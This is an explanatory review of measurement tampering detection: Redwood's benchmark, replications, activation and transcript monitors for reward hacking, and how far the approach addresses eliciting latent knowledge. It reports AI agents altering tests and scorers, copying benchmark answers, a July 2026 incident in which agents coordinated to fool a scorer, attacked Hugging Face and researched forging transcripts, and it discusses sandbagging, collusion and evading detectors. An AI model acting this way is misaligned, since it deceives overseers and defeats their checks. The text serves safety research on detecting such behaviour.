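| Vault | 0.95 | 0.985 | 25% | 8% |
| Stories | 0.86 | 0.961 | 55% | 20% |

If the new figures are right, evidence probing is a considerably better detector than the 2023 results suggested. On the stories, it discards a fifth of the real successes in the new figures, compared with more than half in the 2023 results.

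ACE came within 0.01 of evidence probing on the vault, which puts its score at about 0.975 or higher. On the stories, it fell short of evidence probing but beat the baselines by a wide margin. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but trailed ACE on both, by more on the stories. These results appear in a chart, with exact scores printed only for evidence probing.

ACE did this without using the untrusted measurements in its own loss, so the small gap on the vault is impressive. The result also suggests that detecting this kind of tampering may not require the contradictory readings that evidence probing relies on.

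Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with only two baselines, the predictor's aggregated forecast and a probe trained on the trusted set. Instead of the probe, Roger and colleagues had fine-tuned a new model on the trusted set. The rerun also left out dirtiness probing, PACE and EFT, so nobody knows whether ACE would beat them under the same conditions. Comparing ACE's new score with their old ones would be a mistake, because evidence probing's score changed so much in the rerun.

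Daniels and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from chance differences in the predictor's training, which depends on random starting weights and the order of the examples. For the stories, this is more plausible than luck in choosing the test examples. The original validation set had about 88 fake and 108 real positives, so a score of 0.86 has a sampling error of roughly 0.03, too small to plausibly explain a gap of 0.10. The 2023 error bars would not have shown differences from training. For every dataset except the vault, Roger and colleagues calculated those bars by resampling the validation examples 1,000 times, which measures how much a score depends on the test examples but not how much it varies between training runs.

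Luck is a weaker explanation for the difference in the vault scores. The original score seems to be an average over eight variants, and the new one is an average over eight seeds, so most of the luck should have cancelled out in both. An unrecorded difference in how the two teams trained their predictors seems more likely. For the stories, the new predictor was a slightly smaller Pythia model, so greater model size can't explain the improvement there.

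An aspect of the predictor's training that neither team was studying may have changed the score on the stories by 0.10. The differences between methods in the 2023 results may be no larger than that, especially on the three datasets without repeated runs. The broad pattern probably holds, but the exact order of the methods on the stories and the text dataset deserves little confidence.

### Weak predictors, missing structure or weak methods?

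Roger and colleagues don't know why their methods fail where they do. The problem may be the methods themselves, or datasets that don't resemble real tampering. They also attribute the low scores on the functions dataset to the predictors, and each of these three explanations fits some of the failures.

The detectors do worst on the text and functions datasets, where the predictors are also weakest. Weak prediction limits how well any detector can do, but it doesn't explain why the detectors fell so far short of that limit on the functions dataset. The ground-truth probe scored well above the simple baselines there, and it reads the same representation as the other probes. The representation therefore contained some usable information about which functions were correct, and none of the methods managed to extract it.

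Roger and colleagues were surprised that the simple baselines did better than their own methods under these conditions. The measurement predictor's weakness may be part of the reason. One baseline never uses the predictor, so a bad predictor doesn't affect it. The other is the predictor's own forecast, and a bad predictor may even help it. If the predictor fails to detect that a bug will get past every test, it may give a lower forecast to code that looks wrong, which would make the forecast a rough guide to correctness.

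Roger and colleagues mainly stress missing structure as the explanation, since failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the text and functions datasets. This explanation fits the text dataset poorly, because evidence probing worked there too, though not nearly as well as the ground-truth probe. It may have worked because contradictions in that dataset often come from one or two imitation edits, and a fake positive has three. The contradictory examples would then teach the probe to recognize edits that also appear in a successful fake, even though a person who saw the mismatch would not suspect tampering. If so, evidence probing needs only partial fakes that resemble complete ones, whether or not they look incriminating, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the theory behind it.

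EFT's failure on the stories dataset is the clearest evidence against any of the methods. The predictor is good, the ground-truth probe is almost perfect, and the contradictions between the auditor's checks are informative, so neither a weak predictor nor a missing clue can explain the failure. The network may lack the direct link from truth to aggregated forecast that EFT tries to isolate, or EFT may fail to isolate it. Too little data could also contribute, since EFT adjusts the whole network and the stories dataset has only a few thousand examples. But EFT also failed on the functions dataset, which has more than 100,000 examples.

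The 2025 rerun makes the methods harder to judge. Evidence probing's original score on the stories suggested that it missed much of the predictor's latent knowledge, but the same simple method closed most of the gap when used with a different predictor. The low score in 2023 may therefore have been partly due to the predictor. A model can forecast measurements well and still be one on which evidence probing performs poorly.

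No one has separated these explanations on the functions dataset, though a stronger predictor would help. If a current model predicted the test results almost perfectly and evidence probing then worked, the old predictor would have been the problem. If the ground-truth probe improved but the detectors did not, the problem would be the dataset's structure or the methods. Roger and colleagues expected these simple techniques to "seriously fail in some core measurement tampering cases", whatever caused the failures on these two datasets.

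### Few people have used the benchmark

When Oliver Daniels reviewed the Redwood blog post, he counted only two citations of the paper and found no work on the forum that used the datasets directly. He called the limited follow-up disappointing because the benchmark lets researchers from different parts of the field compare their methods on one problem.

He thought it would probably have helped to submit the paper to a machine-learning conference, define tampering formally and make the datasets less convoluted, though he recognised that all this would have taken the team time. The datasets and code were public from the start, so access wasn't the obstacle.

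A researcher trying to replicate the vault predictor also had to ask, in the comments on the post, how the team calculated its AUROC for individual measurements. The team said it pooled the forecasts for all the measurements instead of averaging a separate score for each. The same researcher asked whether the predictor's training had included next-word prediction. The team replied that the main experiments gave it a weight of zero and that it hadn't mattered much, although the paper describes such training for the stories and text datasets. Small discrepancies like this could lead two careful teams to produce different predictors.

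Daniels mentioned in his review that he planned to use the benchmark in a forthcoming paper, and the ACE paper followed in 2025. It appears to be the only published work from 2024 to 2026 that tests new detectors on the Redwood datasets, and it covers the two on which the original methods did best. The results for the text and functions datasets, including every failure on the most realistic of the four, still come only from the 2023 experiments.

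## From fixed datasets to AI agents that tamper

The Redwood detectors sorted examples that researchers had prepared in advance. Such detectors are meant to sort an AI's actions during its training, so that the training stops rewarding successful tampering.

### Turning the acting model into a predictor

Roger and colleagues suggest making the measurement predictor out of the AI that acts. Developers can keep the acting model's internal representation and train a new output that forecasts measurements. One round of training might go like this:

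1. The AI attempts many tasks, and the developers record its actions and the measurements.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the AI to predict the measurements from the actions.
3. They train a detector on the copy's internal representation and score every attempt whose measurements are all positive.
4. They reward the attempts that pass, withhold or reduce the reward for suspicious ones, and repeat the process with the updated AI.

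An AI that forges a bank statement has to know how to do it, so a predictor made from the acting model should understand the tampering at least as well as the AI did when it carried it out. The fixed datasets didn't guarantee this, and the predictor for the functions dataset often couldn't predict that a bug would get past the tests.

In the discussion under *Measurement tampering detection as a special case*, a defender of the method describes a version that uses human raters. The raters score a report that lists the AI's actions and their effects on, for example, a codebase, a bank account or a factory's supplies. The detector lowers the reward if the AI interfered with any part of the process, including the raters.

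### Where to set the threshold

Developers have to decide which scores are too low to reward. The label-free method that Roger and colleagues used on the vault fits two bell curves, or Gaussian distributions, to the scores of apparent successes:

*f*(*s*) = *π* × *N*(*s*; *μ*₁, *σ*₁) + (1 − *π*) × *N*(*s*; *μ*₂, *σ*₂)

Here *N*(*s*; *μ*, *σ*) is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The lower curve represents the fakes, and *π* is their share. A standard fitting procedure finds the five values that make the observed scores most likely. In any bell curve, 5 per cent of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of *μ*₁ + 1.645*σ*₁ should let through 5 per cent of the fakes. If the lower curve has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is 0.29.

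Suppose an AI makes 10,000 attempts with the same mix as the vault's untrusted training set: 40 per cent real positives and 10 per cent fake positives. The filter misses 3.8 per cent of the fakes, as evidence probing did on the vault with a threshold meant to miss 5 per cent. Suppose it also discards 20 per cent of the real positives.

| | Attempts | Rewarded without the filter | Rewarded with the filter |
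|---|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Fake positives | 1,000 | 1,000 | 38 |
| At least one negative measurement | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fakes as a share of rewarded attempts | | 20% | 1.2% |

The share of fakes among the rewarded attempts hardly depends on the assumption that the filter discards 20 per cent of the real positives. If it discarded a third of them, fakes would make up 1.4 per cent of the rewarded attempts. The share of fakes that the filter misses matters much more. If it missed half of them, fakes would make up 13.5 per cent.

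The filter also changes which behaviour earns more reward. If the AI can complete a fake nine times out of ten, tampering earns 0.9 × 0.038, or about 0.034 rewards per attempt. Honest work earns more if it succeeds more than about 4 per cent of the time, so tampering is still the better strategy on tasks that the AI can almost never do.

Developers could remove this exception by subtracting a point for each flagged attempt instead of only withholding the reward. Tampering would then earn an average of 0.9 × (0.038 − 0.962), or −0.83 points per attempt, which is worse than failing honestly. A fifth of honest successes would also be wrongly flagged and lose a point, but honest success would still earn 0.6 points on average.

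These averages can hide one tampering method that works. If all 38 missed fakes came from a method that the AI had used 50 times, that method earned a reward 76 per cent of the time, almost as often as honest success did, and further training would make it more common. Roger and colleagues can accept some tampering at first, as long as the detectors eventually learn from their failures and eliminate it. But a detector can't learn from a failure until somebody discovers it.

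Commenters on Redwood's post disagree about whether a detector has to keep learning in this way. One argues that if tampering was the best strategy, an AI trained against a fixed definition of it will probably find another strategy that has most of the same effects but falls outside the definition. Another expects tampering to look so different inside the AI that a fixed technique could be enough. That would require a detector without large blind spots, and the existing detectors probably have some, since the vault results varied considerably with the set of tricks.

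Successful training would also make the threshold harder to set, because the remaining fakes could be too few to form a separate cluster for the fitting procedure to find. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 scores 1,000 apparent successes, and the scores of fakes and real positives again follow bell curves of equal width. If 200 of the successes are fake, about 100 fakes and 15 real positives score below the centre of the fakes' curve. If only 12 are fake, about 6 fakes and 18 real positives score below it, so the fakes no longer stand out as a cluster.

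Roger and colleagues think it plausible that discarding a fixed percentage of the most suspicious attempts would be enough in practice. This avoids the curve-fitting, but the percentage has to be generous. If developers discard 10 per cent of the apparent successes and 20 per cent are fake, at least half of the fakes will remain.

They also suggest combining several detectors. Dirtiness probing missed 3.5 per cent of the vault's fakes. If its misses were independent of evidence probing's, only 0.13 per cent of the fakes would get past both. But both probes read the same representation, so they are likely to miss many of the same fakes.

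### When failed tampering becomes scarce

Evidence probing uses examples whose measurements disagree. An AI in training gets a reward only when all its measurements are positive, so it learns to avoid producing these examples. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts to fake three measurements as the AI improves, assuming each fake succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance that each fake works | All three readings faked | Readings disagree | All three readings negative |
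|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 750 | 125 |
| 90% | 729 | 270 | 1 |
| 99% | 970 | 30 | 0 |

In the last row, the probe has 30 examples to learn from and 970 fakes to catch. A filter that works also leads to a shortage of failed attempts, because an AI that stops tampering stops producing them. Other methods may need many successful fakes, which Roger and colleagues note could be a problem in a deployed system.

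One proposal for producing more evidence is to have people stage partial tampering, which should be feasible even where nobody could fool every measurement at once. The weakness is that the staged examples would leave out tricks people don't understand, which are the ones the detector is most useful for.

Developers could also train a version of the AI to tamper, for example by penalising contradictory measurements less, and collect its attempts in an environment where tampering does little harm. These attempts should be closer to what the real AI would do. But training a model to cheat may also change its behaviour in other ways. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models that learned to reward hack also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors. Developers would have to keep such a model well away from ordinary use.

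A small coding model can produce many failures without special training. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, to make tests pass by any means necessary. On held-out problems where it could edit the tests, 2,478 of its 15,200 attempts contained a shortcut such as altered tests or fixed answers. Only 333 of these passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. A stronger model would presumably fail less often.

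Jiang and colleagues also found that treating failed shortcuts as harmless makes detectors much worse. On the same problems, detectors trained to recognise only successful shortcuts had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising shortcuts of any kind, while detectors trained on both failed and successful shortcuts scored 0.95 or higher. This supports collecting failures, but it doesn't test whether a detector trained on failures alone can catch successes, which evidence probing relies on.

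Roger and colleagues mention another idea that needs no failed attempts. Developers could train a series of increasingly powerful predictors to forecast a continuous quantity, such as a company's reported profit. The forecasts might change slowly from one predictor to the next, then jump at the first one powerful enough to predict that the AI will forge the accounts. The idea works only if developers can find a measurement that behaves this way.

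### Cheating by real agents

In 2023 the researchers had to create the examples of tampering themselves, but by 2025 evaluators were finding AI agents that cheated without being asked to. NIST, the US standards institute, listed several cases in November 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had seen models "modifying the tests or scoring code", often successfully. The testing company Scale AI caught models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. On a benchmark of software bugs, agents looked through a project's history for information about its later state.

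NIST counts all of these as cheating because they violate the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. Only altering the tests and scoring code is clearly measurement tampering. If evaluators restore the original tests and rerun them, the faulty code fails, but an answer copied from the web is still correct when they check it again. The evaluators wanted to know whether the model could find the answer unaided, which the score never measured directly.

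NIST also describes an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. This fits the earlier calculation, in which tampering helps an AI most on tasks it has almost no chance of doing.

To test whether monitors can catch such behaviour, METR released a dataset called MALT in 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks:

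| Kind of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking that nobody had prompted | 103 |
| Other notable behaviour that nobody had prompted, such as giving up early | 81 |
| Deliberate underperformance or similar behaviour, mostly prompted | 1,505 |
| Harmless, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, not checked | 8,229 |

The counts don't add up exactly because a transcript can have several labels. In one case, the agent had to make a training script run faster while still training the model. It skipped the training and linked to the existing reference model, which guaranteed that the result would differ very little from the reference. This one action made the script look both fast and accurate, much like the trick of replacing the whole vault with an imitation.

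The largest known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. They worked together on general methods for fooling or tampering with the benchmark's automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They included Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the original ELK report, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the 2023 paper's lead authors.

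The agents also researched ways to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had solved the task. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, a copy of the same report, reports only crude forgeries and no successful edit of the original transcripts. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes two further incidents on 19 July, this time on OpenAI's own systems. It also reports that agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Cheating in a hacking test is less surprising, because the test involves exploiting software flaws. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI agents, found the cheating on other tasks more concerning because it suggested the misbehaviour might be more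 deeply rooted.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* stresses that the agents in the attack lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible. That limits what the attack implies about released models, but it is less reassuring about training and testing, when developers would use a tampering detector.

### Do the 2023 assumptions hold?

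The Redwood datasets are designed for cases where an AI has to fake several measurements separately. Software tests provide many measurements, but one edit can corrupt them all. In an example from Quan and colleagues, a model replaces the function that checks its answers with one that always reports success. If that edit fails, all the measurements may be negative, so evidence probing would have no contradiction between them to use.

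The assumption that failed tampering leaves evidence holds up better, although much of that evidence is in the agent's actions rather than its measurements. A deleted test is suspicious even if the remaining tests all fail. In July 2026, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working out how to cheat.

A clean trusted set is harder to obtain than it seemed in 2023. Developers can no longer assume that a model's easy, early work is honest if the model has already learned to cheat elsewhere. METR estimates that 6 per cent of its unchecked "harmless" transcripts, or about 490, have the wrong label. That is nearly five times the 103 confirmed cases of unprompted reward hacking. Human review can solve this problem as long as reviewers understand what they are reading.

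The 2023 datasets also treat each example separately. In July 2026, agents shared their discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent could therefore corrupt a scorer, and another could benefit without doing anything suspicious itself. Roger and colleagues expected tampering by outsiders to be irrelevant in most cases, but when many agents work together, each agent's outsiders include all the other agents.

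The biggest mismatch between the recent incidents and the cases Redwood's methods are for is that overseers could usually find out the truth by running hidden tests, reading the transcripts or inspecting the altered files. Redwood's methods are for cases where nobody can do this. The incidents therefore show that agents will tamper, but not yet in ways that only the model understands. Being able to check also gives researchers labelled examples of cheating, which Redwood deliberately did without.

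### Detecting cheating from activations

Several research groups have used such labels to train detectors on a model's activations, or internal representations. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two variants of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features, and trained linear classifiers on those features to tell the two variants apart. They then tested the classifiers on new variants whose training data contained 5 to 90 per cent reward hacking.

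They compared the results with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags. Across all variants trained on some reward hacking, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. A high F1 score can be misleading when hacks are common, because a detector that flags everything scores 0.90 if 82 per cent of the answers are hacks.

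Their training labels also identify the kind of model rather than the kind of answer, so a classifier could learn to recognise a model trained on reward hacking and flag even its honest answers. This would help a developer decide which model to distrust, but not which answers to reward.

Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling individual attempts by a single model. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems, and GPT-5.4 judged most of them from the final code, the tests and the results. A person checked 305 of the test attempts and agreed with 97 per cent of their labels.

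Their main activation probe scores each piece of text the model writes, using a weighted sum of activations from two layers, and averages the eight highest scores. Averaging over the whole answer could dilute the signal from cheating that takes up only a line or two. The probe's AUROC was 0.987 when comparing attempts at the same problem, so it couldn't have succeeded just by learning which problems tend to lead to cheating. It adds about 3 milliseconds because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. It can also run before the answer is finished, and its AUROC was already 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the final answer.

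That score includes honest failures among the negatives, so it isn't the same as Real vs Fake AUROC. A closer match is the probe's score of 0.993 on attempts that passed the visible tests when the model couldn't edit them.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a design closer to ELK, with separate probes for a model's assessment of whether code is correct, its prediction of the grader's verdict, and its reasoning about exploits. The researchers track all three during training on a fixed set of honest solutions, hacks and ordinary failures. They aim to follow and influence these representations rather than classify answers, but a tampering detector would flag the combination of a low correctness score and a high predicted grade.

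### Detecting cheating from transcripts

A simpler approach is to give another language model the transcript and ask whether the agent cheated. On the manually checked part of MALT, METR's best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for deliberate underperformance. At a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of harmless transcripts, they caught 80 to 90 per cent of the bad ones.

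If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained cheating, a monitor that caught 85 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would flag 85 real cases and 495 harmless ones. People could review all 580, but a developer who automatically punished every flagged attempt would mostly be punishing honest work.

METR's selection method may also make detection look easier than it is. METR found the reward hacking partly by searching transcripts for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and a monitor that reads text can use the same words as clues. Access to the agent's written reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, since the cheating usually appears in the code, but it helped a great deal in detecting deliberate underperformance, which may leave no other evidence.

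Quan and colleagues combined examples from eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive language models as monitors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best monitor had an overall AUROC of 0.962. But the four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long transcripts in which agents use tools. Quan and colleagues caution that these two datasets differ from the others in several ways, so length alone may not explain the drop.

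The four monitors were 98 to 100 per cent accurate on direct changes to the code that computes a reward, but only 54 to 72 per cent accurate when an agent interfered with the test environment, for example by changing a time limit. Both can be measurement tampering. The lower range comes from at most 43 examples, so it is only a rough indication.

| Detector | What it reads | Labelled cheating used in training? | Result |
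|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Activations | Yes, by model variant | F1 of 0.76–0.96 |
| Jiang and colleagues, probe | Activations | Yes | AUROC 0.987 |
| Jiang and colleagues, file classifier | 22 features of the final files | Yes | AUROC 0.985 |
| Jiang and colleagues, text monitor | Text | No | AUROC 0.785 |
| METR, best monitor | Transcripts | No | AUROC 0.96 |
| Quan and colleagues, best monitor | Transcripts | No | AUROC 0.962 |

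The results come from different data, so only the three by Jiang and colleagues are directly comparable. In those three, the probe seems far better than the text monitor, but the monitor was a small model not trained for the task. A simple classifier using features of the finished files did almost as well as the probe, so the visible evidence was sufficient and the text monitor failed to use it. Combining the activations with the file features raised the AUROC to 0.997, so the two sources complement each other.

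The activation results are also not a direct improvement on evidence probing's 0.93 or 0.985 in the vault, because Jiang and colleagues trained their probe on labelled cheating. It is therefore comparable to Redwood's ground-truth probe. Its score suggests that the information is easy to read from the model once somebody supplies the labels. Another model produced those labels by reading the code and test results, so the experiment can't show whether activations would reveal cheating that a reader would miss.

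### Detectors under pressure

Roger and colleagues did not train any AI to evade their detectors. Later research found that training a model against an internal detector can greatly reduce cheating, but can also teach the model to evade the detector.

As a next step, they proposed an experiment that would give an AI an incentive to tamper, train it against a detector built without labelled examples of tampering, and use a hidden ground truth to measure how much it tampers and how well it does the task. Researchers would have to decide how to turn the detector's output into a reward, when to retrain the predictor as the AI changes, and how to let the AI explore new solutions without exploring new ways to tamper. Jiang and colleagues have built much of what this requires, including an agent that cheats, hidden tests and a detector that works during training. Researchers could also use their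 data to test evidence probing directly, by withholding the labels and training the probe only on clean attempts and contradictory test results.

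## How much of the general problem tampering detection would solve

If a detector kept working even when developers trained an AI against it, the developers could stop rewarding faked results. Roger and colleagues think this would solve a large part of ELK. They write that detecting tampering would solve "average-case narrow ELK in nearly all cases", provided that the overseers can measure the outcome robustly when nobody tampers with the measurements.

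If the claim covers only outcomes that meet this condition, it is almost true by definition, because overseers with good measurements and a reliable tampering detector can work out what happened. If it means that nearly all the outcomes people care about meet the condition, it is a bold claim about what people can measure. Roger and colleagues seem to intend the bold claim. They call tampering detection the case of ELK with the best product of tractability and importance, and they think it is important because it covers a broad range of outcomes.

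### Narrow questions and average cases

The word "narrow" comes from the original ELK report, where Christiano and colleagues use it for questions that people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. For example, suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he answers "7" after tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it. A narrow solution doesn't have to report the machines, because people had no explanation for the "7" beyond chance. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and someone has replaced the relevant part of Bob's brain with a machine that makes him say "Paris", it would be plainly wrong to report that he gave this answer because he learned it in school.

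Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If the AI keeps people safe and gives them time to become wiser, they can postpone the hard questions about what they want.

"Average-case" seems to mean that the detector is right often enough that training doesn't systematically reward tampering. It can make occasional mistakes if each one does little harm. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They want a training strategy that works however far developers scale up their models and whatever those models learn. They worry that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another.

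*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the human simulator problem and proves a theorem that illustrates how hard it is to get such a guarantee. In one example, an AI learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. The labels are all correct in training, but the engineer would miss some subtle bugs in other code. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of one that answers honestly.

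Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training. If the engineer's training labels contain mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will imitate the engineer.

The theorem doesn't rule out tampering detection. It is about certainty, so a method could still produce honest agents most of the time, which is enough for an average-case solution. It also applies only to feedback on behaviour, whereas a probe reads the model's internal representation. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability-based feedback for future work. But reading the representation doesn't guarantee detection either, since ARC's Fermat example suggests that some fakes might be impossible to recognise even there.

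### A power plant and a research lab

Roger and colleagues imagine a human overseer who sees an AI's inputs and outputs, along with measurements of every consequence that could affect a judgement of its work. Training requires that judgement soon after each action, probably within a week in most cases, so the overseer can consider only short-term consequences.

Their favourable example is an AI that runs a power plant, where the worst ordinary failures are concrete and appear quickly. The AI might buy and resell electricity instead of generating it, or hack the electricity meters.

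These two failures require different remedies. If the owner measures only sales, an AI that trades electricity appears successful without corrupting any measurements, so a tampering detector has nothing to find. The owner has to measure the plant itself, for example with meters on the generators and records of fuel use. To pass off trading as success, the AI would then have to fake those readings too, which a tampering detector could catch. Tampering detection therefore helps in this example only if someone first chooses the right measurements.

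A reader of Redwood's blog post pointed out that an owner can monitor only a small part of the world, and asked about an AI that takes over the world to protect its power plant from being shut down. The reply was that a gradual takeover would require many actions, which should have measurable effects on the small part of the world the AI can influence at first. The reader found it hard to imagine sensors that could reveal whether a model had escaped.

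Roger and colleagues also describe a task where their approach would fail. Suppose AIs do alignment research and have strong intuitions about how to solve the problem, but can't explain them. People might recognise a complete solution but be terrible at judging the steps towards it. An AI could then avoid producing good research without anybody finding out. Within a week, the overseers could measure whether its experiments ran and whether reviewers liked its drafts, but all these measurements could be accurate without showing whether the research was leading anywhere. A perfect tampering detector wouldn't help, because the AI wouldn't have tampered with anything.

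The AI may well know that it is holding back its best ideas. This latent knowledge matters a great deal, and it is arguably narrow too, since people understand the question "Do you know of a more promising approach?" The example therefore shows a gap in what ELK covers.

Tampering detection can suit tasks that people can't follow. In the discussion under *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a defender of the method imagines a successor to the protein-structure model AlphaFold that designs useful proteins by trial and error. A laboratory could measure whether a protein works even if people never understood why. The defender expects tampering detection to be most useful in cases like this, where developers need an AI to take actions people can't understand and have to train it on outcomes.

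Even with perfect oversight after the fact, an AI could still interfere with its own training, either by influencing how training changes its weights (gradient hacking) or by never trying the behaviour that developers want to reward (exploration hacking). Roger and colleagues think countermeasures exist but are not sure they are good enough.

### Rare actions with catastrophic results

A mistake in training is tolerable if the next round can correct it, but a single action could cause a catastrophe that later training can't undo. Overseers may not have the resources to check every action. If they check one in a hundred at random, a catastrophic action has a 99 per cent chance of escaping review. Measurements also come after the action, so even a check that finds the problem may come too late to prevent the harm.

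Roger and colleagues suggest checking predictions before the AI acts:

1. The AI proposes an action but doesn't carry it out.
2. A predictor forecasts what the measurements would be.
3. A detector reads the predictor's internal representation and scores the action for signs of tampering.
4. The overseer looks at the forecasts and the score, then allows or blocks the action.

This is possible because none of the 2023 detectors needs the actual measurements to judge a new example. Training the AI on forecasts should also be safe if they are its own best guesses, because it can't then exploit a difference between its own predictions and what the overseer sees. Developers can get these by continually training the AI to predict consequences. To make it practical to check every action, they could also train the predictor to forecast what the overseer would conclude after a full review.

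Detectors may not be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. On the vault, evidence probing missed 3.8 per cent of the fakes at the chosen threshold, which might be low enough that an AI would not gain by tampering in ordinary training. But if an AI made 20 catastrophic attempts, and the detector had the same independent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 54 per cent.

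The misses might also coincide with the most dangerous actions. A detector could be wrong about only 10 actions in a million and still be useless if those 10 were attempts to seize control. Roger and colleagues mention that this could happen if the predictor colluded with the acting AI. Collusion is easier to imagine in their proposal because the predictor is a fine-tuned copy of the acting AI. A separately trained predictor might be less likely to collude, but it might understand less about what the AI is planning.

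Ordinary training gives little assurance that a predictor is right about rare catastrophes. It penalises average error, which barely rises if the predictor is wrong only about very rare events. Developers also can't train the predictor on the results of catastrophes that haven't happened. In some cases the forecast doesn't make sense, because there is no answer to what people would observe after an action that killed them.

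### Do important tasks have good measurements?

Oliver Daniels accepted that tampering is an important problem and that the benchmark is useful, but thought Redwood had overstated how much a solution would cover. In his view, nobody can construct robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want human-level and superhuman AI to do. He objected that Redwood simply asserted in its post that such measurements are possible.

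The two examples above don't settle this, since one has good measurements and the other doesn't. Many valuable tasks seem to fall between them. A company can measure whether new software runs and how fast, but it may take years to find out whether the design was good. Roger and colleagues grant that some things may be hard or expensive to measure robustly, but they don't survey tasks to support "nearly all".

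In 2024, Daniels turned his objection into a dilemma about human feedback. He asked which important tasks are left for tampering detection if people's judgements don't count as a robust measurement. If they do count, he asked whether the features that make tampering easier to detect than other hidden knowledge still exist.

A reply in the same thread describes a person who examines an AI's proposed action together with a wide range of predictions about what would follow. The predictions can cover anything people might later observe, including the results of tests they might run. The person can question an AI assistant about them, and deliberately looks for contradictions and other signs of tampering. The reply then sorts the possible failures:

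| What goes wrong | Would tampering detection help? |
|---|---|
| The harm appears only after the period that the predictions cover | No |
| People could never understand the harm | No |
| People would normally observe the harm, but the AI covers it up | Yes, this is the intended use |
| The harm is partly observable and partly hidden for the other reasons | Unclear |

This answers half of the objection well. Overseers don't need a purpose-built instrument for every task if they can ask for any observation a person could make. But the proposal still covers only harms that people could observe soon enough, so it doesn't help with the alignment-research example.

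The reply mentions an idea from Christiano and colleagues for dealing with the long term. I might be able to judge only what happens to me over the next 24 hours, such as whether I have eaten and whether anyone has hurt me. I look at the futures the AI is considering and choose the person in them I would most trust to make the next decision, usually a version of myself from tomorrow. That person chooses the next one, and so on, so each person has to judge only a short period. Later people in the chain may understand questions that I can't, and the AI acts on its prediction of what the last of them would want.

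Small, unnoticed influences could still corrupt the chain. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips designs a ten-second advert. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides to spend their life making paperclips, although nothing looked wrong on any day in between. A narrow solution to ELK wouldn't flag this. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many futures that look equally good in advance, and distrusting a conclusion that people reach in only one of them. They acknowledge that formalizing this would be very complicated. According to the reply to Daniels, it is also very unclear how the chain would work, partly because developers have no training data about the distant future.

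A more modest use of tampering detection avoids most of the dispute. A commenter in the thread, drawing on a conversation with the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner, suggests training the AI on some other form of supervision and using tampering detection only to protect particular safety measurements, such as a check for whether anyone has altered the software on the server that runs the model. Developers could penalise suspected tampering or pause the AI when they detect it. This would solve much less of ELK, but it is much more feasible because it requires robust measurements of only a few safety properties, rather than of how well the AI does every task.

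### When people are the measuring instrument

Daniels's question about human judgement has different answers for different kinds of interference. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* counts threatening annotators as tampering, and a failed threat should leave strong evidence. Misleading them is harder to separate from honest work:

| How the AI tries to get good ratings | What a partial failure looks like |
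|---|---|
| It does good work | Some raters approve and others find faults |
| It threatens the raters | A rater reports the threat |
| It alters the records that the raters see | The altered records conflict with other records |
| It presents bad work persuasively | Some raters approve and others find faults |

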